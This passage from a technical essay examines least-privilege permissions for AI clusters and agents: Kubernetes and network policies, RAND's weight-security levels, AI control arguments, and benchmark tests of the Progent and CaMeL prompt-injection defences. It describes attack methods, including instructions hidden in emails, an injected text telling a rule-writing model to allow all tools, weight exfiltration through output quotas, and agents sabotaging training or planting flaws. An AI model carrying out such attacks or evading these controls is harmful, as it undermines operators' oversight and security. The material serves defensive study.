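policyTypes:
- Egress
```

The empty selector matches every pod, and because the rule lists no permitted destinations, all outgoing connections fail. Further policies then add permitted destinations. As with roles, permissions add up, so a connection succeeds if any policy for the sending pod allows it and the rules for incoming traffic at the receiving end also allow it. Most jobs need the cluster's name server among the permitted destinations so they can look up other addresses by name.

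The API server stores these policies, but a separate network plug-in enforces them. If the plug-in does not support policies, the API server accepts them anyway and they have no effect. Even with a suitable plug-in, the documentation for version 1.33 describes several gaps:

- A policy identifies destinations by pod, namespace or numerical address range. To allow one website whose addresses change, an operator needs a proxy or some other tool.
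- A policy cannot force traffic through a gateway or log blocked connections, so an agent that tries hundreds of addresses may leave no record at this level.
- A pod can always connect to the node it runs on.
- Most plug-ins ignore pods that use the node's own network connection.
- If a pod starts before the plug-in has processed a new policy, it may run unprotected for a while.

Network policies reliably cover only TCP, UDP and SCTP, so the direct memory transfers that large training jobs use between nodes need a control in the network hardware.

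### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) shows how one large developer combined these controls. In June 2024, OpenAI ran its research clusters with Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It considered unreleased model weights the most important thing to protect.

OpenAI restricted its research jobs with Kubernetes roles and used admission rules to set a baseline for container privileges and network access. The network blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. OpenAI kept the list short by connecting to cloud services over private links wherever the provider offered them, so this traffic needed no route to the internet. Some higher-risk tasks ran under gVisor.

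OpenAI built a service called AccessManager that sent each staff request for access to the approvers named in a policy. Storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person, an application of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege. Permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set time unless someone renewed them, so an engineer who needed a sensitive folder for one week a year would hold the permission for about a week instead of the whole year. AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles, subject to human review.

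OpenAI kept its infrastructure settings as code. Several people had to approve changes before deployment, and an automated system enforced the expected configuration on every change, usually several times a day. This guards against a buildup of forgotten permissions.

OpenAI also allowed exceptions to the rules, with other safeguards in their place, because research needs change quickly. It did not publish how many exceptions it made, how long permissions lasted or how often approvers refused requests. A security consultancy tested the environment, but OpenAI did not report the findings. The account therefore shows that a leading developer considered such a design workable, but it gives little evidence of how narrow the permissions were in daily use.

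OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, says the company now requires stronger isolation for jobs that run code written by a model. It also says OpenAI has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that people and programs hold even when they aren't using them.

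### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is a British national supercomputer for AI research with 5,448 GPUs in its full design. The paper *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes permissions for its management software that are finer-grained than ordinary Kubernetes roles. Administrators and their tools send every management command as a web request to a gateway, which requires a valid encrypted token and checks what the token permits.

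The narrowest permission covers one verb, such as GET or DELETE, on one endpoint, which is the web address of a single management function. It can also limit the parameters of the request. For example, a monitoring tool could be allowed only to read the power status of one group of nodes. Someone who stole the tool's token could not use it to switch the nodes off.

Isambard-AI separates the jobs themselves much more coarsely. Each tenant (a group of users with its own share of the machine) gets whole compute nodes. The network divides traffic into virtual networks and labels every packet that carries a direct memory transfer. The network hardware enforces the separation, and users can neither see nor change the labels. This covers direct memory transfers, which Kubernetes network policies miss, but it separates whole groups of endpoints and does not check individual transfers.

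McIntosh-Smith and colleagues say that supercomputing centres tend to avoid controls on individual hosts and tightly firewalled network segments because these can slow the machine down or get in the way of new techniques. Management commands, by contrast, are small and infrequent, so an extra check adds almost no overhead. The paper dates from April 2024, when only the first 168 GPUs were in place, and describes the design without testing its security.

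### Rules for one evaluation job

Consider an evaluation job that measures how well a model answers a set of questions. The model is already in the container image. The job has to read one data set, install some software packages from an internal mirror, and write its results. It runs under the service account `eval-march`, in a namespace of its own, with these rules:

| Rule | Enforced by |
|---|---|
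| `eval-march` may read files in `datasets/march` | Storage service |
| `eval-march` may create files in `results/eval-march` | Storage service |
| `eval-march` may download packages but not publish them | Package mirror |
| Its pods may connect to the storage service, the name server and the package mirror, and to no other address | Network plug-in |
| It has no permissions on Kubernetes objects, and its pods get no token for the API server | API server |
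| Its pods must meet the Restricted level | Admission controller |
| Its credentials expire after an hour and stop working when the job ends | The services that issue and check them |

The rules are short, but they are spread over several systems that use different languages. Somebody has to change the storage rule if the data set moves to another folder, and may have to change the network rule if the mirror moves to another address, in which case the job fails until the change is made.

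Now compare these rules with a broad role that gives every job in a project the same access. All the counts are invented:

| What the job can use directly | Broad project role | Narrow rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data sets it can read | 40 | 1 |
| Output folders it can write to | 60 | 1 |
| Stored credentials it can read | 25 | 1 |
| Internal services it can connect to | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 155 | 6 |
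| Internet access | Any address | None |

The narrow rules cut the job's direct reach by 96%, from 155 resources to 6, and remove its internet access. These totals count every resource equally, but if one of the 25 credentials belongs to an administrator, removing the job's access to it may matter more than every other change in the table.

### The package mirror in the reach graph

The permissions can also form a directed graph, in which each point is a program or a resource and an arrow from A to B means that A can use or affect B. The job's direct reach is everything one arrow away, while its transitive reach is everything it can get to by following any number of arrows.

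Suppose the package mirror has internet access and also supplies software to 200 other jobs, which between them can use all 40 data sets and all 60 output folders:

```
evaluation job -> March data set, results folder, mirror credential
evaluation job -> storage service, name server, package mirror
package mirror -> internet
package mirror -> 200 other jobs
200 other jobs -> 40 data sets, 60 output folders
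```

The arrow leads from the mirror to the other jobs because they run whatever software the mirror supplies. An intruder who controls the mirror can put malicious code in a package and wait for the jobs to install it.

Under the narrow rules, the evaluation job can transitively reach the 6 resources it can use directly, the 200 other jobs, and the remaining 39 data sets and 59 output folders, for a total of 304 plus the internet. Under the broad role, it can reach the original 155 resources and the 200 jobs, for a total of 355 plus the internet. The narrow rules therefore cut direct reach by 96% but transitive reach by only 14%.

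These totals overstate the danger, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. Connecting to the mirror is easy, but taking it over requires a flaw in its software. Similarly, the storage service can read every folder on the cluster, but it checks each caller's permissions before it returns a file, so an intruder would have to break or trick it to get files those permissions don't cover.

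A more useful measure is k, the smallest number of services an intruder must take over to reach a given resource from the job. For the internet, k is 0 under the broad role, because the job can connect directly. With the narrow rules and a mirror that works as intended, k is 1. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had designed its new network controls so that compromising a single job or supporting service would not be enough to give access to the internet. For a job that already runs hostile code, that requires k to be at least 2.

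### The confused deputy

An intruder may not need to take over the mirror. If the mirror downloads from any address a caller gives it, the job can use it to contact the internet, and k falls back to 0. This can happen even though the mirror's software has no flaw in the usual sense and every permission works as written.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system let Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, write to its own system directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records.

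Hardy argued that no line of the compiler's code was clearly at fault. The compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify to the operating system which set to use for each file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have protected other sensitive files, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped legitimate users from writing there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two sets of permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

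A package mirror is in the same position as the compiler. It has internet access for its own work and accepts addresses from jobs that lack it. An audit of the jobs' permissions would find nothing wrong, because the internet access belongs to the mirror. The same applies to any service that acts for many callers under its own identity, such as a build server or a web cache.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. (Linux capabilities are a different mechanism.) A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not provide one for that file. Many object stores offer a similar mechanism, signed links, which let the holder read or write one file for a limited time. A job could pass such a link to a helper service, which would then need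 no storage permissions of its own for that task.

Capabilities prevent confusion but do not protect against a takeover. A mirror that downloads new packages needs internet access, and an intruder who controls the mirror gets that access too. An operator can reduce this risk by splitting the mirror into two programs. One downloads approved packages from the internet and accepts no requests from jobs. The other serves the packages to jobs and has no route to the internet. An intruder in the evaluation job would then have to take over both programs to reach the internet, so k rises to 2. However, researchers have to wait for someone to approve each new package.

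The split does not protect the other 200 jobs, which still install software from the server that the evaluation job can attack. Separate servers for each project would limit how far a malicious package could spread. Alternatively, each job could check packages' digital signatures, with the signing key kept off the server so that an intruder there could not forge them.

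## Three views on how narrow permissions should be

In the evaluation-job example, narrow rules removed 96% of what the job could use directly but only 14% of what it could affect through other programs. Specialists disagree about what an operator should conclude from results like these. Some would still give every process only the access its task needs, because an attacker may compromise any process. Others would put most of their effort into a few strong barriers, such as separating clusters and leaving out network routes, because people can't check thousands of small rules. Some researchers who study the risks of AI agents doubt that fixed rules of either kind can be enough, since they expect useful agents to need access as broad as an employee's.

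### Tight scoping for every process

One view is that permissions should be narrow because an operator can't prevent every compromise. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security company Sophos, advises defenders to assume that attackers will at some point control the model, and to contain the damage with process boundaries, separate credentials and egress filters outside the model. Sophos compares this with a change in ordinary computer security a decade ago, when defenders stopped trying to keep all malicious software from running and began to limit what it could do. With prompt injection, attackers can take control of an agent without breaking into any machine. They hide instructions in a document or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

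The second premise is that the harm depends on what the process could already reach. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams that connected to customers' Salesforce accounts. Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, writes in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that the tokens carried broad access that people rarely reviewed, and that the attackers used it to copy data from more than 700 organisations. Narrower tokens could have exposed less data, but they probably would not have stopped the theft altogether, because a sales agent has to read some customer records to do its job.

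Tight scoping is also possible only if somebody can work out what each task needs and turn it into rules. Government security agencies want organisations to do this for agents. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance in May 2026. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts over 100 recommendations in the guidance's 30 pages. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk tasks. The agencies warn that lapses in managing privileges "can change the impact of a buggy agent from minor to catastrophic", according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

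The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, also advises organisations to give agents the minimum access for the shortest time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if its operator can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. In August 2026, after several incidents involving AI models, the NCSC published more specific interim advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC recommends a distinct identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, and networks that deny connections by default. The NCSC also advises operators to include every key and logged-in session an agent holds when assessing the damage it could do.

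AI developers can't easily follow the advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks, because they run agents on the same research clusters that train their models. They therefore have to decide how much access to give agents around their most valuable assets.

### RAND's recommendations on model weights

Detailed recommendations for AI developers come from the research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed more than 30 experts about protecting model weights from theft. RAND describes five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each for a more capable attacker:

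| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main recommendations on access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A small number of roles, such as engineering and IT |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Track which people and programs can reach each resource, and frequently remove permissions they don't need |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, and no permanent access |
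| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Weights on physically separate machines, with hardware that limits output |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for models in production |

Least privilege at SL1 is far coarser than the rules for `eval-march`, since a whole department may share one role. SL2 leaves out insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

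At SL3, RAND would stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. Staff would use one of three interfaces:

- A set of functions that the security team has reviewed. For example, one function could run a researcher's input through the model and return the result from its final layer, and another could return the gradients, which are the numbers that training uses to adjust a model.
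- A server where researchers can run any code on the weights, but which limits how much data comes out.
- A computer or network with no outside connections, in a room where guards keep electronic devices from entering or leaving.

RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the output-limited servers, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to copy the weights. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code.

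The reviewed functions need care because a narrow action can have a wide effect. For example, a caller could extract the whole model by repeatedly running a function that returns a single weight by its position. RAND similarly warns that engineers who can run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores its errors in training) could use the scores to extract the weights.

How well per-person output limits protect a model depends on how many people have accounts. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a cap of, for example, 50 accounts. A thief could compress a 1-terabyte model from 16 bits per weight to 4 and still have a decent model, so they would need to take only 250 gigabytes. That would take almost 21 years through one account, but five months through all 50. RAND's example of an overall limit is less than 1% of the weights per year.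 For this model, that is less than 10 gigabytes, which is below a single researcher's yearly quota of 12. An operator would have to choose between the two limits or wait for much larger models.

### Why tight rules are hard to keep

The best objection to tight scoping is that operators can't keep the rules right, even granting that attackers will get in and that the damage depends on what they can reach. Nobody has a complete list of what an agent will need beforehand, and Kovalsky writes that few US federal agencies can currently list on demand even what an agent can reach.

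RAND's strictest measures also protect a single asset, and its study did not cover others. Applying the same care to every data set, log and package on a cluster would be a much larger job.

Supporters of tight scoping can answer that narrow rules sometimes save human attention. NVIDIA recommends that an agent's sandbox (the restricted environment it runs in) block new network connections until a person approves them. A person who sees dozens of these requests a day soon approves them without reading. A tightly scoped list of permitted destinations reduces the requests by letting routine connections through. The list helps only if it covers most of what the agent needs, so it suits repetitive tasks better than open-ended research.

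### A few strong walls

People who prefer walls begin with the number of rules. The hypothetical cluster with 200 job identities needed 60,000 decisions, and if its administrators got 99.9% of them right, 60 would still be wrong. At the same error rate, a wall around the cluster, with 40 rules at its gates, would have about a 4% chance of containing any mistake. Having fewer errors doesn't by itself make the wall safer, because a mistake at the gate may expose a whole project, while most of the 60 would expose one folder. But two people can read 40 rules in an afternoon and reread them after every change.

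Narrow permissions also rely on shared software to enforce them. *Why RBAC Isn't Enough* (Wolf, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose credit, trading and fraud teams train models on one Kubernetes cluster. Role-based access control can stop one team from reading another's secrets through the API server, but all the teams still depend on that server and its single database and, where they share nodes, on one kernel. Ordinary AI software for managing GPUs and multi-node training also usually needs permissions across the whole cluster, so installing it for one team gives a controller access beyond that team.

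According to DIGIT, the NCSC considers an isolated, disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust approach for particularly high-risk activities. At SL4, RAND would shrink the exposed part of the system until people can review all of it, often by hand. Much popular machine-learning software would probably fail such a review because it depends on so many other packages.

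Isolating a room can also make work inside it easier. In RAND's isolated room, engineers may run any code on the weights and produce unlimited output, since none of it can leave electronically. A researcher who needs to explore a model freely may prefer this to requesting each new permission.

The cost of isolating teams depends on where they are separated. Wolf describes separate clusters as a real but expensive solution, because each cluster needs its own management software, upgrades and GPUs. Two teams that each need 400 GPUs, but in different weeks, can share a pool of 400, whereas separate clusters would require 800 in total.

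Wolf prefers a compromise called the virtual cluster, in which each team gets its own API server, running as a container inside a larger cluster. Each team can administer its own cluster without gaining rights over anyone else's, and all the teams share the same GPUs. Wolf works for ClearML, which sells software to run such clusters, and overstates the isolation by writing that a team's containers have no path to the underlying machines. In Wolf's comparison table, separation between nodes is only partial, because the teams still share them. An intruder who compromises a shared node's kernel can therefore move between virtual clusters, unless the operator also gives each team its own nodes or virtual machines.

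The main objection to isolating a cluster is that isolation doesn't restrict what jobs and people inside it can do. An evaluation job with permission to write to all 40 data sets in an isolated cluster can delete or corrupt all of them without crossing the cluster's boundary. An employee with legitimate access and the same permissions can do the same.

Useful clusters also need controlled entry and exit points, because data and packages have to come in and results have to go out. Someone must decide what may pass, for whom, and in which direction. Those decisions are also fine-grained permissions, though there are fewer of them. Wolf treats tighter roles and network policies as necessary groundwork for isolation. RAND likewise calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail.

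### Broad access for AI workers

The third view comes from AI control, a field that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they try to get around their operators' limits. It starts from two ways companies already protect themselves. In the first, a cloud provider lets huge numbers of customers run whatever code they like and relies on software to enforce fixed rules. These rules should keep customers out of each other's private storage, whatever they do.

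The provider's own engineers are harder to restrict, since some of them maintain the machines that hold customers' data. The company has their colleagues approve sensitive commands and review new code before it runs. These checks take human labour, but they are workable because there are far fewer engineers than customers. An engineer also has few chances to probe for weaknesses, because the company can dismiss or prosecute anyone it catches.

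Agents that do the work of engineers and researchers would, on this view, combine the hard parts of both cases:

1. They would need the broad access that engineers have, because each missing permission leaves the agent waiting for a person.
2. Access that broad exposes too much of the system for fixed rules to protect.
3. Agents could outnumber the staff, so people could not review their actions as they review one another's.

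A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the scale of the staffing problem. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, 5% of them need approval, and each approval takes three minutes, its approvals take five hours of human time a day. A thousand such agents would need 625 reviewers working eight-hour days.

If the argument is right, operators should put less effort into perfecting rules and more into monitoring what agents do, probably using other AI models. AI control researchers have complained that security staff at AI companies seem to be planning instead for small, locked-down systems that agents use from outside. However, the claim that agents will need such broad access is a guess. Its proponents said so in 2025 and considered it very important to find out whether they were right.

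### Tool proxies and training interfaces

The most promising reply is to redesign the work so that agents need less access. Companies already do this for their engineers, who perform many routine tasks through internal tools with a few safe actions instead of logging in to the machines. An operator can do the same for an agent with a tool proxy, a program that stands between the agent and a service. Suppose an agent fixes bugs in a code repository:

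1. The agent asks the proxy to propose a change, and specifies the repository and files.
2. The proxy checks the agent's identity and looks up its current task.
3. It checks that the task covers this repository and that the change leaves the deployment settings alone.
4. It sends the proposal to the repository with a credential that the agent never sees.
5. It records the request and the result.

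The agent can't merge the change into the main code through the proxy, so a person or another program has to do that. If the agent held a repository token itself, it might also be able to delete branches or read other projects. The NCSC's August 2026 advice includes proxies of this kind, which apply rules specific to the service they protect rather than only checking its address.

A proxy can become a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler did, so it has to check each request against the permissions of the agent that sent it. One overly general action can also defeat the purpose of the proxy. If the proxy runs any command the agent supplies, the agent has the proxy's full access again.

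Operators can also divide a task among several agents. One could write code in a test environment, another could review and merge it, and a third could control access to sensitive data. But a single agent that does the whole task is cheaper and often works better, so commercial pressure favours broad access even where a narrower design is possible.

Training seemed the hardest case for this approach. Researchers who adapt a model usually write a program that loads the weights and runs whatever calculations they choose, and that program can also save a copy of the weights. By one informal estimate from 2025, about 90% of researchers who do this work at leading AI companies run their programs on machines with access to the weights.

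In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines released Tinker, an interface for training open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A researcher's program runs on their own computer and sends Tinker a few kinds of request: to compute gradients from training examples, update the model, generate text from it, or save its progress. Researchers can build most common training methods from these operations, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. None of the operations lets researchers run their own code on the machines that hold the weights.

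Tinker keeps its costs down with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Many users can then share one copy of the original model. Each training step has to cross the network, so training may be slower than with a program that runs beside the weights.

Tinker is relevant here because it resembles the reviewed functions RAND proposed for SL3, and because a company built it and found users for it. Its models are public, so it isn't protecting secret weights, but an AI developer could put a similar interface in front of its unreleased models. The interface would also let the developer record every training run and every answer, which it can't reliably do when researchers run the model themselves.

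Some research doesn't fit narrow permissions. People who study a model's internal workings need its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One million activations of 10,000 numbers each, at two bytes per number, take up 20 gigabytes, or 20 months of one researcher's quota under RAND's proposal. The analysis could run beside the model, but then the interface would have to accept instructions from researchers, which gives an attacker more to exploit. Even so, if only a tenth of researchers needed direct access, the security team could concentrate on watching them.

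The redesign also does less to protect the work agents produce than to protect the weights. An agent that trains a model through a narrow interface can still deliberately train it badly or teach it harmful behavior. An agent that writes security software can leave a flaw in it with only permission to propose code. Reviewers have to catch these problems, so there is still some reason to monitor agents even if they need much less access than proponents of monitoring expect.

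### Four questions that divide the views

Supporters of tight scoping count every permission they remove as a reduction in damage, while supporters of walls would count only those that an attacker would have used and could not have replaced by another route. If processes never use most of the permissions they hold, removing the unused ones has little downside, but the benefit still depends on which routes an attacker has left.

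How narrow permissions should be depends partly on how often the rules are wrong and how much harm the errors and extra work cause. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels, especially about measures that would slow research. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought limiting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable. Wolf says that when a platform team restricts access but can't provide alternatives quickly, AI teams move their work to unofficial machines or ask for overly broad accounts.

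A small security team can maintain a few security boundaries, but writing per-task permissions for thousands of agents takes far more work. Since 2024, some AI safety researchers have proposed that AI models write these permissions, which would reduce that work but give AI a role in setting its own limits.

The limits may not hold against capable agents. The NCSC warns that agents may discover configuration weaknesses or flaws in the controls around them. An agent that searches for gaps may soon find one that a training script never would. Government agencies are already preparing for failures. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST and two other US agencies have listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to recovery.

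## How much harm narrow permissions prevent

The most direct way to test whether a restriction prevents harm is to run the same attack with and without it, as researchers have done for containers and AI agents. Evidence from real organisations is weaker, because companies with narrow permissions differ from others in many ways. In the formula for the net gain in security, all of this evidence concerns P, the expected harm that new rules prevent.

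### Known exploits against default containers

Lin, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*, found that 50 of 88 Linux exploits (57%) still worked under the default settings of Docker, a widely used program for running containers. In October 2017 they took the 100 latest exploits from each of four categories in Exploit-db, a public collection of attack code. They removed those that were irrelevant to containers, failed on ordinary Linux or closely resembled others, and tested the remaining 88 by hand.

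| What the exploit achieves | Worked on ordinary Linux | Still worked with Docker's defaults |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leaks sensitive information | 6 | 5 |
| Takes control of a program remotely | 31 | 31 |
| Crashes or overloads a program or the kernel | 15 | 11 |
| Gains administrator privileges | 37 | 4 |

The rows add up to one more than the totals because one exploit had two effects.

Docker stopped none of the 31 remote-control exploits because they attack flaws in the program inside the container. A malicious request to a badly written web server works the same way whether or not the server runs in a container. The container's limits matter at the next step, when the intruder tries to get from the program to the rest of the machine. Docker's defaults stopped 33 of 37 exploits at that step.

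The finer-grained controls (capabilities, system-call filters, and SELinux or AppArmor) together blocked 32 of the 37 exploits. Namespaces and control groups blocked 8, most of which the finer-grained controls also blocked. Docker gave each container 14 of the 38 capabilities Linux had at the time. When Lin and colleagues considered a container that could also change network settings, which takes one more capability, the number of successful exploits rose from 4 to 11. They thought operators would often need to grant that capability.

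This is good evidence that a short list of privileges can stop real attack code, and that one addition to the list can undo much of the benefit. But all the exploits were public, and most were written for ordinary Linux. An attacker whose exploit failed in a container could modify it or try another. The study also compared Docker's general-purpose defaults with no container, so it does not show how much an operator would gain by writing separate rules for each job.

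### Removing unneeded system calls

Several research teams have gone beyond Docker's defaults by tailoring system-call filters to individual programs. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues built *Confine* (2020), which examines the code of a containerised program and its dependencies, lists the system calls the code could make, and blocks the rest. In tests on 150 public Docker images, it disabled at least 145 of 326 system calls for more than half of the images. The filters also blocked access to 51 known kernel vulnerabilities.

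*RSDS* (2020) combined this kind of code analysis with observation of the running program. It allowed 69% to 86% fewer system calls than Docker's default profile, and its developers reported that the containers still worked. *Confine: Fine-grained System Call Filtering for Container Attack Surface Reduction*, a successor to the first tool, also restricts the values a program may pass to a system call, and its developers tested it on 27 images. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) generates container policies from observed behaviour.

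These studies count what an attacker can no longer use, not breaches. An intruder needs only one working route, which may go through a system call the program needs. One of the four exploits that defeated Docker's defaults in 2018 used a flaw in `setsockopt`, which programs use to configure network connections. A filter for a networked program would probably have to allow that call, however many others it blocked.

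Attackers may also have more than one exploit. Suppose a filter removes 44% of system calls, roughly Confine's figure of 145 out of 326, and each kernel exploit has a 44% chance of depending on a removed call. The filter then stops an attacker with one exploit 44% of the time. If the attacker has three unrelated exploits, the filter stops all three only about 9% of the time. The true figures could be better or worse, because flaws are not spread evenly across system calls, and rarely used calls may contain more of them than heavily tested ones.

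Many thefts do not involve the kernel. An intruder who controls a training job with read access to the model weights can copy them using ordinary file and network calls, which the job's filter has to allow.

### Progent and CaMeL

Experiments with AI agents address this question more directly because they measure the harm and the lost work in the same test. Most use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The full set has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Attack success is the share of these cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Task completion is the share of users' tasks that the agent finishes.

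*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to restrict an agent's tool calls. Each rule names a tool and the arguments the agent may give it. If a user asks for a Slack message summarizing recent emails, the rules might let the agent read 20 emails and send Slack messages only to `alice`. A hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger then fails, because no rule allows the agent to send email. A language model writes the rules for each task and can propose changes during it, but ordinary software checks every tool call against them before the call runs.

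With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The developers report that task completion held up on both. Both tests used a deliberately careless set-up in which the user approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion of permissions, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero.

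The developers excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the hotel listings could simply falsify them, and that a human would be fooled too. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of permissions, but it leaves out a kind of harm that permissions can't prevent.

CaMeL instead divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order. The other, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as emails. Software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can refuse a tool call if the data should not go to that recipient. Instructions hidden in an email can change the content of a summary, but they cannot add a step to the program. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses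 Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's developers reported that no attacks of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded, and that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Some of CaMeL's benefit comes from separating the program from untrusted text rather than from permissions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with no data policies, leaving this separation as the only protection. Attack success in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo still fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Reading CaMeL's results as support for narrow permissions would therefore credit permissions with the effect of this separation.

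### Later retests

Independent tests agree that both systems stop most injected instructions, but they found much larger losses of useful work than the developers did.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a small security vendor, reran Progent with a weak open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo. They repeated the whole test three times. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but task completion during attacks fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. In banking tasks, Progent cut attack success from 19.0% to 1.9% without reducing completion, while in Slack tasks completion fell by more than half. The same weak model also wrote the rules, which may explain some of the drop in task completion. The study has not been peer reviewed.

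*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports tests of Progent and CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. With Progent, 24 of 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 59 of 97 tasks when not under attack. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of those tasks.

The broadest retest, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared ten defences using five models, and also used harder, more open-ended tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark. The table sets some of its results beside those of Shi and colleagues and Narisetty and colleagues. In each pair, the first figure is for an undefended agent and the second for a protected one.

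| Test | Defence | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues: GPT-4o, AgentDojo | Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | Reported as maintained |
| Narisetty and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, part of AgentDojo | Progent | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1%, during attacks |
| Ma and colleagues: Claude Haiku 4.5, Slack tasks | Progent | 3.8% → 1.9% | 95.2% → 81.0% |
| Ma and colleagues: Claude Haiku 4.5, Slack tasks | CaMeL | 3.8% → 0% | 95.2% → 23.8% |
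| Ma and colleagues: GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | Progent | 59.1% → 12.7% | 46.7% → 6.7% |
| Ma and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDyn | Progent | 50.5% → 4.1% | 36.7% → 1.7% |

The value of a defence depends on the model it protects, as the Claude Haiku 4.5 rows show. That model already resisted almost all the attacks, so CaMeL had little left to prevent, but it reduced the number of Slack tasks the model completed from 20 of 21 to 5. With Progent, the model completed 17.

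On AgentDyn, Progent left the agent able to do almost nothing, so part of the fall in attack success there comes from blocking the user's own tasks. Ma and colleagues explain that when a request doesn't specify the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list", the rules Progent derives from it often allow only reading. These rules block an attacker's payment or message, but also the legitimate ones on the list.

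Enforced rules need not reduce task completion this much. A newer system called ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it can trace the value back to the user. On AgentDyn, an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE, close to the 46.7% it completed with no defense, and 2.9% of attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Several of the AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, so its results need independent testing too. Better models may reduce the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the work lost under their extended version of CaMeL tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

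Scoring also affects these figures. Shi and colleagues found that AgentDojo counted one attack as successful whenever the harmful call appeared in the record, even if Progent had blocked it, and they corrected those results by hand. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses this problem by reporting both AgentDojo's own rate and one that counts an attack as failed if the policy denied every harmful call.

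### What the attackers could adapt to

A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks and still fail against one designed to beat it. This has happened to systems that try to recognise malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues describe research in which attackers who knew the defence broke most of 12 such systems more than 90% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues raised attack success against one text filter from zero to 28%.

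Permission rules have held up better, although the attackers had limited options:

- Shi and colleagues aimed their attacks at the model that writes Progent's rules. One injected text told it to allow all tools, and another method searched automatically for wording that worked. Attack success rose only slightly.
- Narisetty and colleagues disguised the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised. Attack success was 2.6%, lower than with the standard attack, possibly because the milder wording also persuaded the agent less often.
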